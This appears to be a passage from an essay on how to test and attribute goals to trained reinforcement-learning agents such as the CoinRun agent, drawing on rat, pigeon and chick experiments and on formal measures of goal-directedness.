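The constants depend on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could have the shortest program of all. The result holds for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs are considerably more complex than the odd ones, mainly because a sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

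This reason is weaker for a small game-playing agent. "It wants the corner and takes the shortest route" may be far shorter than any table of moves, but it is also a short program for producing the policy, and the odd pairs can be described with that program too. The sensible account can therefore be simpler by at most a small constant. Orseau and colleagues similarly found that a program of fixed length turns any agent into a device.

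The theorem also covers agents that learn, because a situation can include everything that has happened so far. So no experiment on behaviour can identify a goal without some further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

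Animal psychologists rely on assumptions about what a treatment changes. If a rat becomes ill after eating sugar, they assume that it wants sugar less but knows just as well how to get it. These assumptions may be wrong, but other experiments can check them, unlike a bare preference for one planner over another.

### Making the food worth less

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the first experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate the pellets and received injections that made them ill soon afterwards. A comparison group also had the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. Both groups could then press the lever again, but received no pellets. The rats that had learned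 to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the others.

Withholding the pellets during the test is essential. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats might have stopped simply because each press now had an unpleasant result. Instead, they had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked. Habit alone would have kept them pressing, so to press less they had to combine what they knew about the lever with the pellets' new value.

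The test changes the value of an outcome but not the way to get it. Moving the water in a maze, which Abel and Ho also class as devaluation, is different because a rat that returns to the old place may still want water and wrongly think it is there. A false belief about where the pellets come from would not explain why a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants.

But a rat can fail this test without having a habit. In later experiments, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose in a single session and made them ill once. These rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. It seems they had to discover that they now disliked it. Rescorla, by contrast, found that rats responded less even without another taste.

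Balleine and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on how close an action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or, for half of the rats, to do these in the opposite order. The rats then had one session in which the sequence earned sucrose. Eight were injected immediately afterwards, which made them associate the sucrose with illness, and the other eight were injected six hours later, which did not. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the two groups did not differ in the first action.

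In another experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately. Half of them then tasted the sucrose again, and the rest had water. Tasting it again reduced the first action but not the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the expectation of food directly affects actions close to it, while actions farther away depend on what the animal has learned from experience about the food's value.

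These results help in thinking about trained agents, such as the Q-learning agent that valued stepping onto the coin at 10 and the two earlier moves at 9 and 8.1. If an experimenter places the agent next to the coin several times and penalises touching it by 10, the value of stepping onto the coin will fall, but the other two values will not change until the agent makes those moves again. The agent will therefore run towards a coin that it has learned to avoid at the last step. The rats behaved similarly before they tasted the sucrose again. Another taste was enough to change their first action, whereas further experience of the coin alone would never change the agent's earlier moves. The rats evidently had some way of connecting the first action with the present value of the sucrose, which a simple Q-learner lacks.

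Rats' actions are usually sensitive to devaluation early in training but become less so as training continues. It would be unwise to apply this finding directly to networks, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent trained for 200 million steps still runs to get the outcome that first made running worthwhile.

### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

Another test makes a response prevent the outcome it might seem meant to produce. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, trace it to Sheffield's work on salivation in dogs. One dog, Vicki, salivated through 800 trials in which salivating cancelled her food. The version with pigeons builds on a discovery by Brown and Jenkins. They lit a small disc, or key, on the wall of a cage and then gave the pigeon grain from a feeder below it. The pigeons got the grain whatever they did,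 but 68 of 70 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials.

Williams and Williams (1969) then made pecking prevent the reward. On each trial, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the pigeon pecked the key. All ten pigeons trained on this omission schedule from the beginning started pecking, and nine persisted. Other pigeons, which had previously earned grain by pecking, continued to peck for more than 1,000 trials after the rule changed.

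A pigeon that pecked only to get grain would stop if it knew that pecking cancelled the grain. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether pigeons might not have learned this rule by giving the same birds two kinds of trial. Pecking a red key cancelled the grain, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, but they didn't stop pecking the red key. Williams and Williams also found that if a second key lit up at the same time, and pecking it didn't affect the grain, pigeons pecked mostly at that one. When the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without signalling the change, the birds soon switched keys.

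It is tempting to conclude that the pigeons knew what pecking did and couldn't help themselves. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, offer a simulation in which the preference for the harmless key does not require such knowledge. It combines two ways of learning. One system learns what each action leads to and chooses the action that will bring the most food. The other attaches a value to each feature of the surroundings, such as the key or the feeder, and favours approaching the most valuable one. After each step, it changes the value V(f) of the feature f to which the action was directed, in proportion to

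r + γ max V(f′) − V(f),

where r is the food received, γ discounts the future, and f′ ranges over the features that are present next. The simulated pigeon adds up the recommendations of the two systems, with a weight for each.

In the second system, the light gains value whenever the pigeon doesn't peck, because food follows. This makes the pigeon more likely to peck next time. When it does, no food comes and the light loses some of its value, so the behaviour can go back and forth indefinitely. Simulated pigeons that gave this system a high weight lost almost half of the available food. They also preferred a harmless key, because food always followed when they pecked it. The simulation shows that this mechanism could explain the behaviour, but it is not strong evidence that real pigeons work this way, because Lesaint and colleagues adjusted its settings by hand to match the general pattern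 of the results.

Experimenters also disagree about how persistent pigeons are. In Williams and Williams's procedure, a peck turned off the light, which may be why the pigeons pecked. Schwartz, in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, ruled this out for his own birds by keeping the light on after a peck. They still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials. But in another laboratory, three out of four pigeons stopped pecking once their pecks no longer turned off the light immediately. Sanabria and colleagues found that pigeons pecked much less over time, and that the remaining pecks were no more frequent than expected if the light had nothing to do with food. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that some pigeons give more weight to the attractive light than others do.

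Where the pecking persists under the omission schedule, getting food does not fully explain it. But the persistence does not show whether the pigeon wants to peck the light or the light merely triggers pecking. The same problem would arise with an agent that kept running to the wall after learning that this made the coin disappear. Its behavior would be evidence against coin-seeking, but the agent could still be either a wall-seeker or a rule-follower.

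### Chicks that chase their food away

The pigeons did best by doing nothing, but the chicks in Hershberger's (1986) *An approach through the looking-glass* had to do the opposite of what they would normally do. Hershberger put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. A mechanism tracked the chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking farther than usual. For the other half, it moved twice as far. If a chick in this second group walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moved 20 centimetres away, and the gap grew by 10 centimetres. The chick could only reach the cup by walking away from it.

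Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute to reach the cup on each. Each arrangement had two groups, one in which only the cup moved and one in which everything the chick could see moved with it. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the two groups succeeded in 94 and 99 per cent of trials. When it moved twice as far, they succeeded in only 22 and 35 per cent, and kept chasing the cup away. Chicks started farther from the cup only after a run of successes, so the more successful chicks usually had a harder task. On the last day, Hershberger also switched off the mechanism, and every group then reached the cup in at least 96 per cent of trials.

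The final trials make it hard to argue that the unsuccessful chicks had lost interest in the food or couldn't walk to it. They had also seen the cup retreat many times, which should have weakened any false belief that walking towards it would bring it closer. They lacked the ability to use a different means of reaching the food. Hershberger explains this by a feedback loop in which the chick acts to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it is trying to see. When the effect of its movements is reversed, the loop increases that difference.

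This explanation does not fit neatly under either goal or habit. A feedback loop has a target and can correct for many disturbances, including a cup that moves half as far as the chick, but the direction of its correction is fixed. The CoinRun agent, which finds its way past new arrangements of pits and monsters, might likewise be flexible in some respects and completely rigid in others. Testing it on levels that require a detour to the left would help to show where it is flexible and where it is rigid.

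### The same lever as a sign or a target

A feature that predicts reward can become attractive in itself to one animal and remain only a signal of reward to another. Flagel and colleagues (2011) studied rats for which a lever appeared shortly before food arrived elsewhere in the cage, whether or not they pressed it. According to Lesaint and colleagues, some rats, called sign-trackers, approached the lever and interacted with it more and more eagerly. Others, called goal-trackers, learned to respond to the sight of the lever by going immediately to where the food would arrive. The two groups also differed physiologically and in their response to drugs.

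Both kinds of rat rely on the lever, so removing it would change what both do. An experimenter who tested only for reliance would miss the difference between them. A goal-tracker uses the lever much as a coin-seeker uses the wall, as information about something else. A sign-tracker goes to the lever itself, although it also eats the food.

This still doesn't show that the lever is a goal for the sign-tracker. If the rat approaches the lever out of habit, it should keep doing so after the food has been paired with illness. If it approaches because it expects food, making the food unattractive should weaken the approach. If the lever has value of its own for the rat, devaluing the food may have no effect. Lesaint and colleagues recommend devaluation experiments to clarify how much of the rats' behaviour is an automatic response. But a rat that kept approaching could be acting out of habit or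 be attracted to the lever itself, and further tests would have to block its usual approach or move the lever to tell which.

The rats' behavior also makes it hard to infer goals from reward history, because both kinds of rats received food under the same conditions but treated the lever differently.

### Agents that see through one colour channel

Before asking whether a trained agent pursues a feature as a goal, we need to know whether it can detect the alternative. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied this in a maze experiment that Langosco and colleagues designed. An agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, as if its goal were to reach yellow things rather than lines.

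Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler version, with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible. This also cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train 100 agents for each set-up and test each agent on 1,000 new mazes. Within each set-up, the agents differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the mazes used in training.

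They measured a preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent looking for a line accidentally stepped on an invisible object in about 20 per cent of mazes, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference. They also recorded the length of each run, because an agent that wanders will eventually reach something. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average and a random one took 96.

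Most of the agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line to the gem. This seems to be due to how computers represent colour. A picture has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel or both, and nothing in training favours one choice over another. An agent that uses the green channel will readily detect a green line or a yellow gem, but may hardly notice a red line.

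To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, where a red line does not show up in the green channel. The agents split fairly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they were relying on the green channel. This relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

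For these agents, reliance on colour looks like a matter of perception. An agent that uses only the green channel detects just one object in the maze, so it has not weighed the red line against the yellow gem. Saying that it values colour more than shape would therefore be misleading. One could still say that its goal is to reach whatever is bright in the green channel. But if that channel is its only way of detecting the target, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has this goal or is trying to reach the line and is mistaken about what the line looks like.

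The other 44 per cent of the variation needs a different explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agents with nearly the same training can acquire different preferences, as the rats did, so a test result from one network may not hold for another trained the same way.

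### Five tests and what they require

The table applies these lessons to CoinRun. It assumes that the coin-seeker thinks the coin is beside the wall, wherever the wall is, and that the rule-follower's rule is to go right and jump over obstacles.

| Test | Coin-seeker with a false belief | Wall-seeker | Rule-follower | Can a frozen policy take the test? | Must it recognise a coin away from the wall? |
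|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wall moves | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall | Keeps going right | Yes | No |
| The agent arrives and finds no coin | Looks elsewhere | Stays at the wall | Keeps pushing right | Only if it has a memory and has learned to search; otherwise it needs further learning | Yes, to finish the search |
| The agent gets the coin in advance | No longer runs to the wall | Runs to the wall | Runs right | Only if it can detect that it has the coin and has learned what this means; otherwise it needs further learning | Yes, unless something else shows that it has the coin |
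| The usual route is blocked and a detour leads left | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Gets stuck | Yes | No |
| The agent is told that the coin is in the middle of the level | Goes to the middle | Goes to the wall | Keeps going right | Only if it already understands such messages; otherwise it needs further learning | No, if the message gives the exact place |

Moving the wall and blocking the route are the tests that best suit a frozen policy. They can expose a simple habit, but they cannot distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. An agent that passes may still be acting from habit, since a more complicated rule could include the wall's position or a way around dead ends. A failure might only mean that the agent never learned to find detours.

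Arriving at an empty wall is the only test in the table where all three accounts make different predictions. In practice, staying at the wall and pushing against it look much the same, and the agent that Armstrong and colleagues saw jumping there could have been doing either. A permeable wall helps tell them apart, because an agent that is only following the rule will go through it. But an agent without a memory will not look elsewhere, whatever its goal.

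Giving the agent its coin in advance is a version of the test in which Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome. The test works only if the agent can tell that it has the coin, so the experimenter must separately check that it can recognise coins. Training the agent to recognise coins by rewarding it for reaching them in various places would also train it to seek them. It might be safer to train the network to predict whether a picture contains a coin, without rewarding it for getting one. Even then, the part of the network that chooses the agent's moves might not use what the rest has learned.

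Further learning causes a similar problem. Suppose an experimenter continues training with an omission schedule, so that touching the wall removes the coin before the agent can get it. If only coins earn a reward, training will eventually discourage running to the wall, whatever the agent's original goal. By then, an agent that originally sought the wall may have learned to seek coins instead. An agent that sought coins all along might adapt faster because it only has to correct a belief, but the speed also depends on the learning algorithm and on how often the agent happens to reach the coin by another route.

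Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by changing the value of the pellets away from the lever and then testing the rats without any pellets. An experimenter could do something similar with a network by placing the agent beside coins in levels with no wall and penalising it for touching them. The experimenter would then freeze the weights and return the agent to the start of an ordinary level. If the agent avoided the coins but still ran to the wall, its running would not depend on the coin's current value. It might be running because its goal was to reach the wall, or out of habit. If it stopped running, the penalty might have changed its goal as intended, or just made it less inclined to move in general. A comparison agent given the same penalties for touching some other object would help distinguish these explanations.

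Telling the agent where the coin is requires no retraining if the agent already understands the message, so the last test in the table is the most practical one for language models. However, GPT-4's response to the mention of C-4 shows that a sentence can change more than the intended belief. To guard against this, the tester can name a different location for the coin on each of several occasions. If the agent goes to each location, and returns to the wall when the message names the wall, the extra text is unlikely to have merely disturbed it. But a system that goes to any location a message mentions would do the same, so some of the messages should give the location of something other than the coin.

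## Whether a proxy-goal attribution can be true or false

For a frozen policy that has no memory and cannot read messages, none of the five tests can distinguish a coin-seeker with a false belief from a wall-seeker. There may be a fact about which of the two the CoinRun agent is that we cannot discover, or there may be no such fact. Realists about goals hold that there is a fact, even if nobody can discover it. On an intermediate view, there is a fact only where one attribution predicts the agent's behaviour clearly better than its rivals. Instrumentalists hold that there is never such a fact, and that talk of goals is only a more or less useful way to describe what a system does.

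### The case for realism

Suppose two rats press a lever equally often for food. The food then makes both ill, and afterwards one stops pressing while the other carries on. It is natural to think that the test revealed a difference that existed before the illness, because the one that stopped had been pressing to get the food and the other had been pressing from habit.

Realists can say the same about networks. If a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker each store beliefs separately from goals, the same edit to their beliefs would make them behave differently from each other, and this is true even if nobody ever makes the edit. Realism also explains why a goal that fits past behaviour should predict new behaviour. If the goal is something in the network that produces the behaviour, we can expect it to keep producing it in a new maze, but we couldn't expect this if the goal were only a summary of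 earlier runs.

Realists have difficulty saying what fact makes a goal attribution true. It could be an internal state, a disposition or a history of selection, and these can support different attributions for the same network. Realists who require a separate internal state have the clearest answer, but the CoinRun agent may have no such state. "It pursues the wall" and "it pursues the coin" would then both be false. That would not refute realism, which does not imply that every network has a goal.

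### Patterns in a noisy picture

Dennett (1991) defends the intermediate view in *Real Patterns*. He illustrates it with pictures of the same black and white stripes, made of 900 dots each, with different amounts of random noise. In some the stripes are obvious, and in one the noise has destroyed them. Listing the colour of every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If enough of the stripes remain, it is shorter to say "stripes, except for these dots". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

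How much shorter it is depends on the noise. If a share p of the dots are wrong, it takes about 900 · H(p) bits to specify which ones, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This comes to 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits when 10 per cent are, and the full 900 when half are.

One picture can also contain more than one pattern. In an invented example, one observer sees plain stripes with 10 per cent of the dots wrong. Describing the stripes takes 40 bits, and specifying the wrong dots brings the total to 462. Another observer sees a more elaborate pattern, which takes 200 bits to describe but gets only 5 per cent of the dots wrong, for a total of 458. Each treats as noise some dots that the other treats as part of the pattern. If they bet on how the picture continues, they will sometimes bet against each other, but both may win far more often than they lose.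 Dennett sees no further fact that would make one of them right. He accepts the same for beliefs and desires. Two observers could attribute different ones to the same person and both predict the person well.

A full description of a frozen network would list its action on every observation. A goal is a shorter description with some exceptions. "It goes to the right-hand end" describes a real pattern in the CoinRun agent's behaviour on the altered levels, but "it gets the coin" hardly does. The mouse's behaviour in the cheese maze may fit two accounts about equally well, one with several goals and one with a single utility function, with each account wrong about different runs.

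A more extreme case is a network that can be described either as a coin-seeker with a fixed false belief or as a wall-seeker, because the two descriptions have exactly the same exceptions. If a description must cover only what the frozen network does, there is no fact about which one is correct, unless a difference in length can decide it. If it must also cover what the network would do after someone edited its beliefs, the two descriptions may differ, in which case the intermediate view gives the same answer as realism. Defenders of the intermediate view therefore have to say which behaviour a description must cover. They also have no exact threshold for "clearly better", but this matters only when the rival descriptions are close.

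### Mazes without cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself. They develop the argument with variations on the mouse example that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does.

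In one variation, the maze contains no cheese, so every strategy for getting cheese is equally good, including wandering at random. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so we cannot tell its best behaviour from random behaviour, and we might as well say that it wants cheese. In the last, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is again as good as any other, and the mouse might seem to be pursuing the black hole.

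MEG gives a score of zero in all three cases. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues, about outcomes that a system cannot influence, covers the missing cheese and, as Rajcic and Søgaard allow, probably the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure that it covers the black hole, because the mouse's moves do lead there. But MEG's definition is enough to settle that case. Every move has the same expected utility, so assuming that the mouse seeks the black hole gives the same predictions as assuming that it moves at random, and the score is zero however the mouse moves.

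Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in a maze without cheese, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get. They conclude that all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, and that the zero does not show a lack of goal-directedness. They are right that a mouse may want cheese where there is none. A mouse that searched every corridor once and then left may well have wanted it. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The zero is therefore a reason to repeat the test with cheese in the maze, and does not show that there is no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese.

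The stone raises a more serious problem if the observer models it as choosing between going left, going right and staying put, with cheese on the right. The stone always stays put. A system that avoided cheese but was otherwise random would stay put half the time, compared with a third of the time for a completely random one. The stone therefore scores ln (1/2) − ln (1/3) ≈ 0.41 for the goal of avoiding cheese. For the goal of staying put, it gets the maximum score of ln 3, or about 1.10. Both scores are zero if the observer models the stone as having no options. That is the better model of a stone, but the observer has to know this before calculating the scores.

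This objection still stands, and MacDermott and colleagues largely concede it. They say that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables and may change if the observer records an outcome in more or less detail. The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

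There can still be a fact of the matter. Whether a key works depends on the lock, but there is a fact about whether this key opens this lock. Similarly, observers who agree on the options, the outcomes and the range of situations will calculate the same score. The objection shows that the score is relative to these choices, so it isn't a property of the network alone. An instrumentalist must also claim that no set of choices is better than any other, and the stone is a counterexample.

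Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss two mice that can smell the cheese and observe each other's decisions as they choose where to go. If the mice compete, what is best for one depends on the other's strategy, and the methods that handle this take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. This makes it hard to measure goals in systems that interact with people or with one another. But there can still be a fact about which goal a system has when that goal is hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". The problem also doesn't arise for CoinRun or the cheese maze, where there is only one learner.

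Rajcic and Søgaard use an experiment to argue against the view that goals are internal states. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. With enough data for reliable statistics, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector. However, anyone could presumably have identified the task by giving a network examples from both tasks and seeing which ones it sorted correctly, so the classifiers' failure does not show that there was no fact about what each network had learned to do. It is also doubtful that sorting points into two groups counts as a goal.

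### How finely to specify a goal

The problem of granularity is harder to solve. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or have it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a goal as a state of the world that meets a list of conditions, to which we can always add another. They ask how we could tell whether a system is directed towards a state that meets the shorter list or the longer one. Goals also have consequences that may or may not be part of them. If the goal is to obtain cheese, would legally owning the cheese satisfy it?

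Experiments can answer some of these questions. Suppose a mouse at a fork always takes the branch with cheese. The goals "any cheese" and "this piece of cheese" both score ln 2, or 0.69. The experimenter then replaces the usual piece with a new one in half of the trials, and the mouse still takes the branch with cheese every time. "Any cheese" still scores 0.69, but "this piece of cheese" scores only half as much, because the usual piece is out of reach in half of the trials and the goal can't be used to predict the mouse's choice in them.

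No series of experiments will answer all such questions, because we can always add another condition, and some conditions make no difference in any situation an experimenter could arrange. MEG doesn't help, because it gives the same maximum score to every goal, however contrived, for which the behaviour is uniquely best, unless the observer adds a penalty for complexity. The granularity objection therefore stands, and we should give up the idea that a network must have one perfectly precise goal.

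But the objection doesn't show, as instrumentalists need it to, that goal attributions can't be true or false. There may be no fact about whether someone who wants coffee wants it in a blue cup, but it is still true that she wants coffee and false that she wants tea. In CoinRun, researchers can test whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Even the more similar goals of being at the wall and being as far right as possible required different actions when Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable.

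In a related argument, Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this as a sign that the environment partly determines an agent's goal, so we cannot always find the whole goal inside the agent. This counts against realists who locate goals entirely in a network's activations or weights. Other realists can accept it, because facts about an agent can depend on its surroundings, just as whether a banknote is genuine depends partly on who printed it.

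Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. For safety, they prefer to run systems in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence without first deciding what the systems' goals are. This is instrumentalism in its most attractive form, because we can record that the CoinRun agent runs past coins and through walls, and prepare for similar failures elsewhere, without settling what its goal is. But researchers can simulate only some of the situations a system will meet, and they need some hypothesis about what it will do in the others. If a hypothesis about its goal predicts those cases well and rival hypotheses do not, that seems to be all a realist could ask for.

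### Every system admits some belief and goal

The best support for instrumentalism comes from mathematics. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start with a complete description of how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs, then ask which beliefs and goals would make that behaviour ideal. They imagine an environment that receives the system's actions and sends back inputs. At each step the environment may also produce a success, which the system cannot observe, and the system's goal is to make success happen at least once. This imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it need not resemble the real one. An observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed in the imagined environment.

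They report that every system admits at least one such attribution, though it may be trivial. The "doom" environment, defined in the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), shows why. Success never happens in this environment, so every way of behaving has the same zero probability of success and is therefore optimal. We can therefore say of a stone, or of a network with random weights, that it believes its situation is hopeless and is acting optimally.

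One could try to exclude such cases by requiring that the system's behaviour be the only optimal behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic systems, which never choose at random, meet this requirement, and that no others do. A system that chooses at random is a mixture of other possible systems, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of those systems must do as well as the average, so the mixture is never uniquely best.

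For any deterministic system, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at each step as long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour. After any other action, success becomes impossible. The system is then certain to succeed eventually. A system that always made its first wrong move at step n would have only n chances, and would fail with probability (1/4)ⁿ, or 1/64 if n = 3. So we can describe any deterministic system as believing that it must act exactly as it does or lose any further chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this description will often be useful. But they see the result as a challenge to methods such as that of Orseau and colleagues, because behaviour can be optimal for some task without having any special feature that identifies it as an agent's.

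Sensible attributions are harder to obtain than trivial ones. An agent that occasionally runs into a monster is not optimal for reaching the end of the level, so an observer who treats it as optimal has to attribute beliefs that make its mistakes reasonable. McGregor and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing a system only with others that have the same limitations. Their example is a driver with no memory who has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, when all the exits look the same. If the driver exits with probability q each time, the chance of success is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half, so choosing at random is this driver's only optimal policy. But the beliefs that an observer attributes to the driver at the start do not update consistently during the journey. The CoinRun agent that Koch and colleagues trained also had no memory, so observers should be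 cautious about attributing beliefs to it.

Another of their examples shows how easily an observer can mistake a system's goal for a belief. Suppose a system has a 0.9 chance of success on its first move. If it succeeds, it enters a room where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters a room where action B would bring its first. The system cannot tell which room it is in or whether it has succeeded. It needs only one success, so it should choose B. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the system believes it is in the room where B works, although the other room is nine times as likely.

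These results show that we learn nothing about a system from the fact that some belief and goal would make its behaviour ideal. They do not show that all such attributions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank them, and suspect that the answer may involve limits on a system's resources. Dennett's criterion already excludes the two trivial constructions, because neither shortens the list of what the system does. The doom environment permits any behaviour, and the environment that punishes every deviation contains the entire list.

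### Whether the inner workings fit a stated problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that looks at a system's internal states and does not compare predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which rewards depend on a hidden condition that the agent can only infer from the signals it receives. Someone first states such a problem and assigns to each of the system's internal states a belief about the hidden condition. The system counts as solving the problem if two things hold:

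- whenever a signal moves the system from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives;
- in every internal state, the system takes the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

In their worked example, a machine stores a single number m between 0 and 1. It performs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula changes m after each signal. Biehl and Virgo interpret m as the probability that the hidden condition is 1, as opposed to 2. Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine performs action 2. According to the stated problem, condition 1 then persists with probability 0.5 and condition 2 changes to condition 1 with probability 0.4, so the chance of condition 1 becomes 0.45. Signal 1 has a probability of 0.9 under condition 1 and 0.4 under condition 2. If the machine receives signal 1, Bayes' rule gives

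(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine's formula also changes m from 0.5 to 0.648. The agreement holds for every other value of m and for the other signal, and 0.1188 is the best threshold for the stated rewards, so the machine passes.

This test is more demanding than asking whether some goal fits the behaviour, because the internal states have to change as beliefs should. But the beliefs only have to be consistent, and the hidden condition need not exist. The test also means little unless someone states the problem independently of the machine. Otherwise any deterministic machine would pass automatically, because we could let the hidden condition be the machine's own internal state and reward it for doing whatever it does in that state.

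The test is least informative for an agent with a fixed belief. Bayes' rule never changes a belief held with certainty, so the belief that coins always lie beside walls passes the test without any updating. If the agent then sees a coin elsewhere, it observes something this belief makes impossible, and the definition places no constraint on what the system does next. An observer can therefore keep interpreting the CoinRun agent as a coin-seeker that is certain coins lie beside walls, whatever it does on levels where a coin is visible away from a wall.

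### What would make "it pursues the wall" false

If defenders of an attribution may always add another belief or refine the goal again, no behaviour can count against it. For "it pursues the wall" to be a substantive claim about a network, it has to meet three conditions:

- it correctly predicts what the network does under interventions that nobody used to choose it;
- it predicts better than "the network follows this rule", taking the length of both descriptions into account;
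- it predicts better than a rival goal combined with a false belief.

The first condition excludes goals fitted to the behaviour afterwards. It follows the suggestion by MacDermott and colleagues that true goals may predict behaviour well when circumstances change. For the second condition, the critic has to state the rule in advance and cannot add a clause after each failure. The same restriction applies to the false belief in the third condition, which should also have a plausible origin in training. If a goal and its rival tie, we can still assert what they have in common. For example, an agent that seeks the wall and an agent that seeks the coin and expects it at the wall both seek to be at the wall, the first as an end and the second as a means.

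The table applies the conditions to the CoinRun agent that Koch and colleagues tested and to the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied. During the mouse's training, the cheese was in the top-right region.

| Attribution | New interventions | Against a rule | Against a rival goal with a false belief | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: it seeks coins and can recognise them anywhere | Fails, because it runs past them | – | – | False |
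| CoinRun: it seeks to be at the wall | Fails, because it runs through a permeable wall | – | – | False |
| CoinRun: it seeks to be as far right as possible | Consistent with the permeable wall | Not tested | Ties | Undetermined |
| Maze: it seeks the corner and ignores the cheese | Fails, because it usually reaches the cheese | – | – | False |
| Maze: it seeks cheese in some situations | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | True |
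| Maze: it also seeks the corner for its own sake | Mixed | Unclear | Not tested | Undetermined |

Researchers described the CoinRun agent as seeking the end of the level because of what it did when they moved the coin. The permeable wall was a new intervention, and the agent never behaved there as a wall-seeker should. Someone could reply that the agent wanted only to touch the wall once and then had no reason to do anything in particular. That is a different claim and needs a new test, such as a level that starts with a wall right beside the agent. An agent that wanted only to touch a wall would have no reason to run in that level.

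The permeable wall is also evidence against the rival hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin and believes it lies beside the wall, since such an agent would have no more reason to run past the wall than a wall-seeker would. If the agent seeks the coin, it must instead believe that the coin is always farther to the right. It would then choose the same actions as an agent that seeks to be as far right as possible, so we cannot tell the two apart by their behaviour while the policy is frozen. A level that requires a detour to the left could still distinguish both from an agent that follows the rule "move right and jump". If the agent took the detour, we could truthfully say that it seeks to get far to the right, but we still could not say whether it does so to reach a coin.

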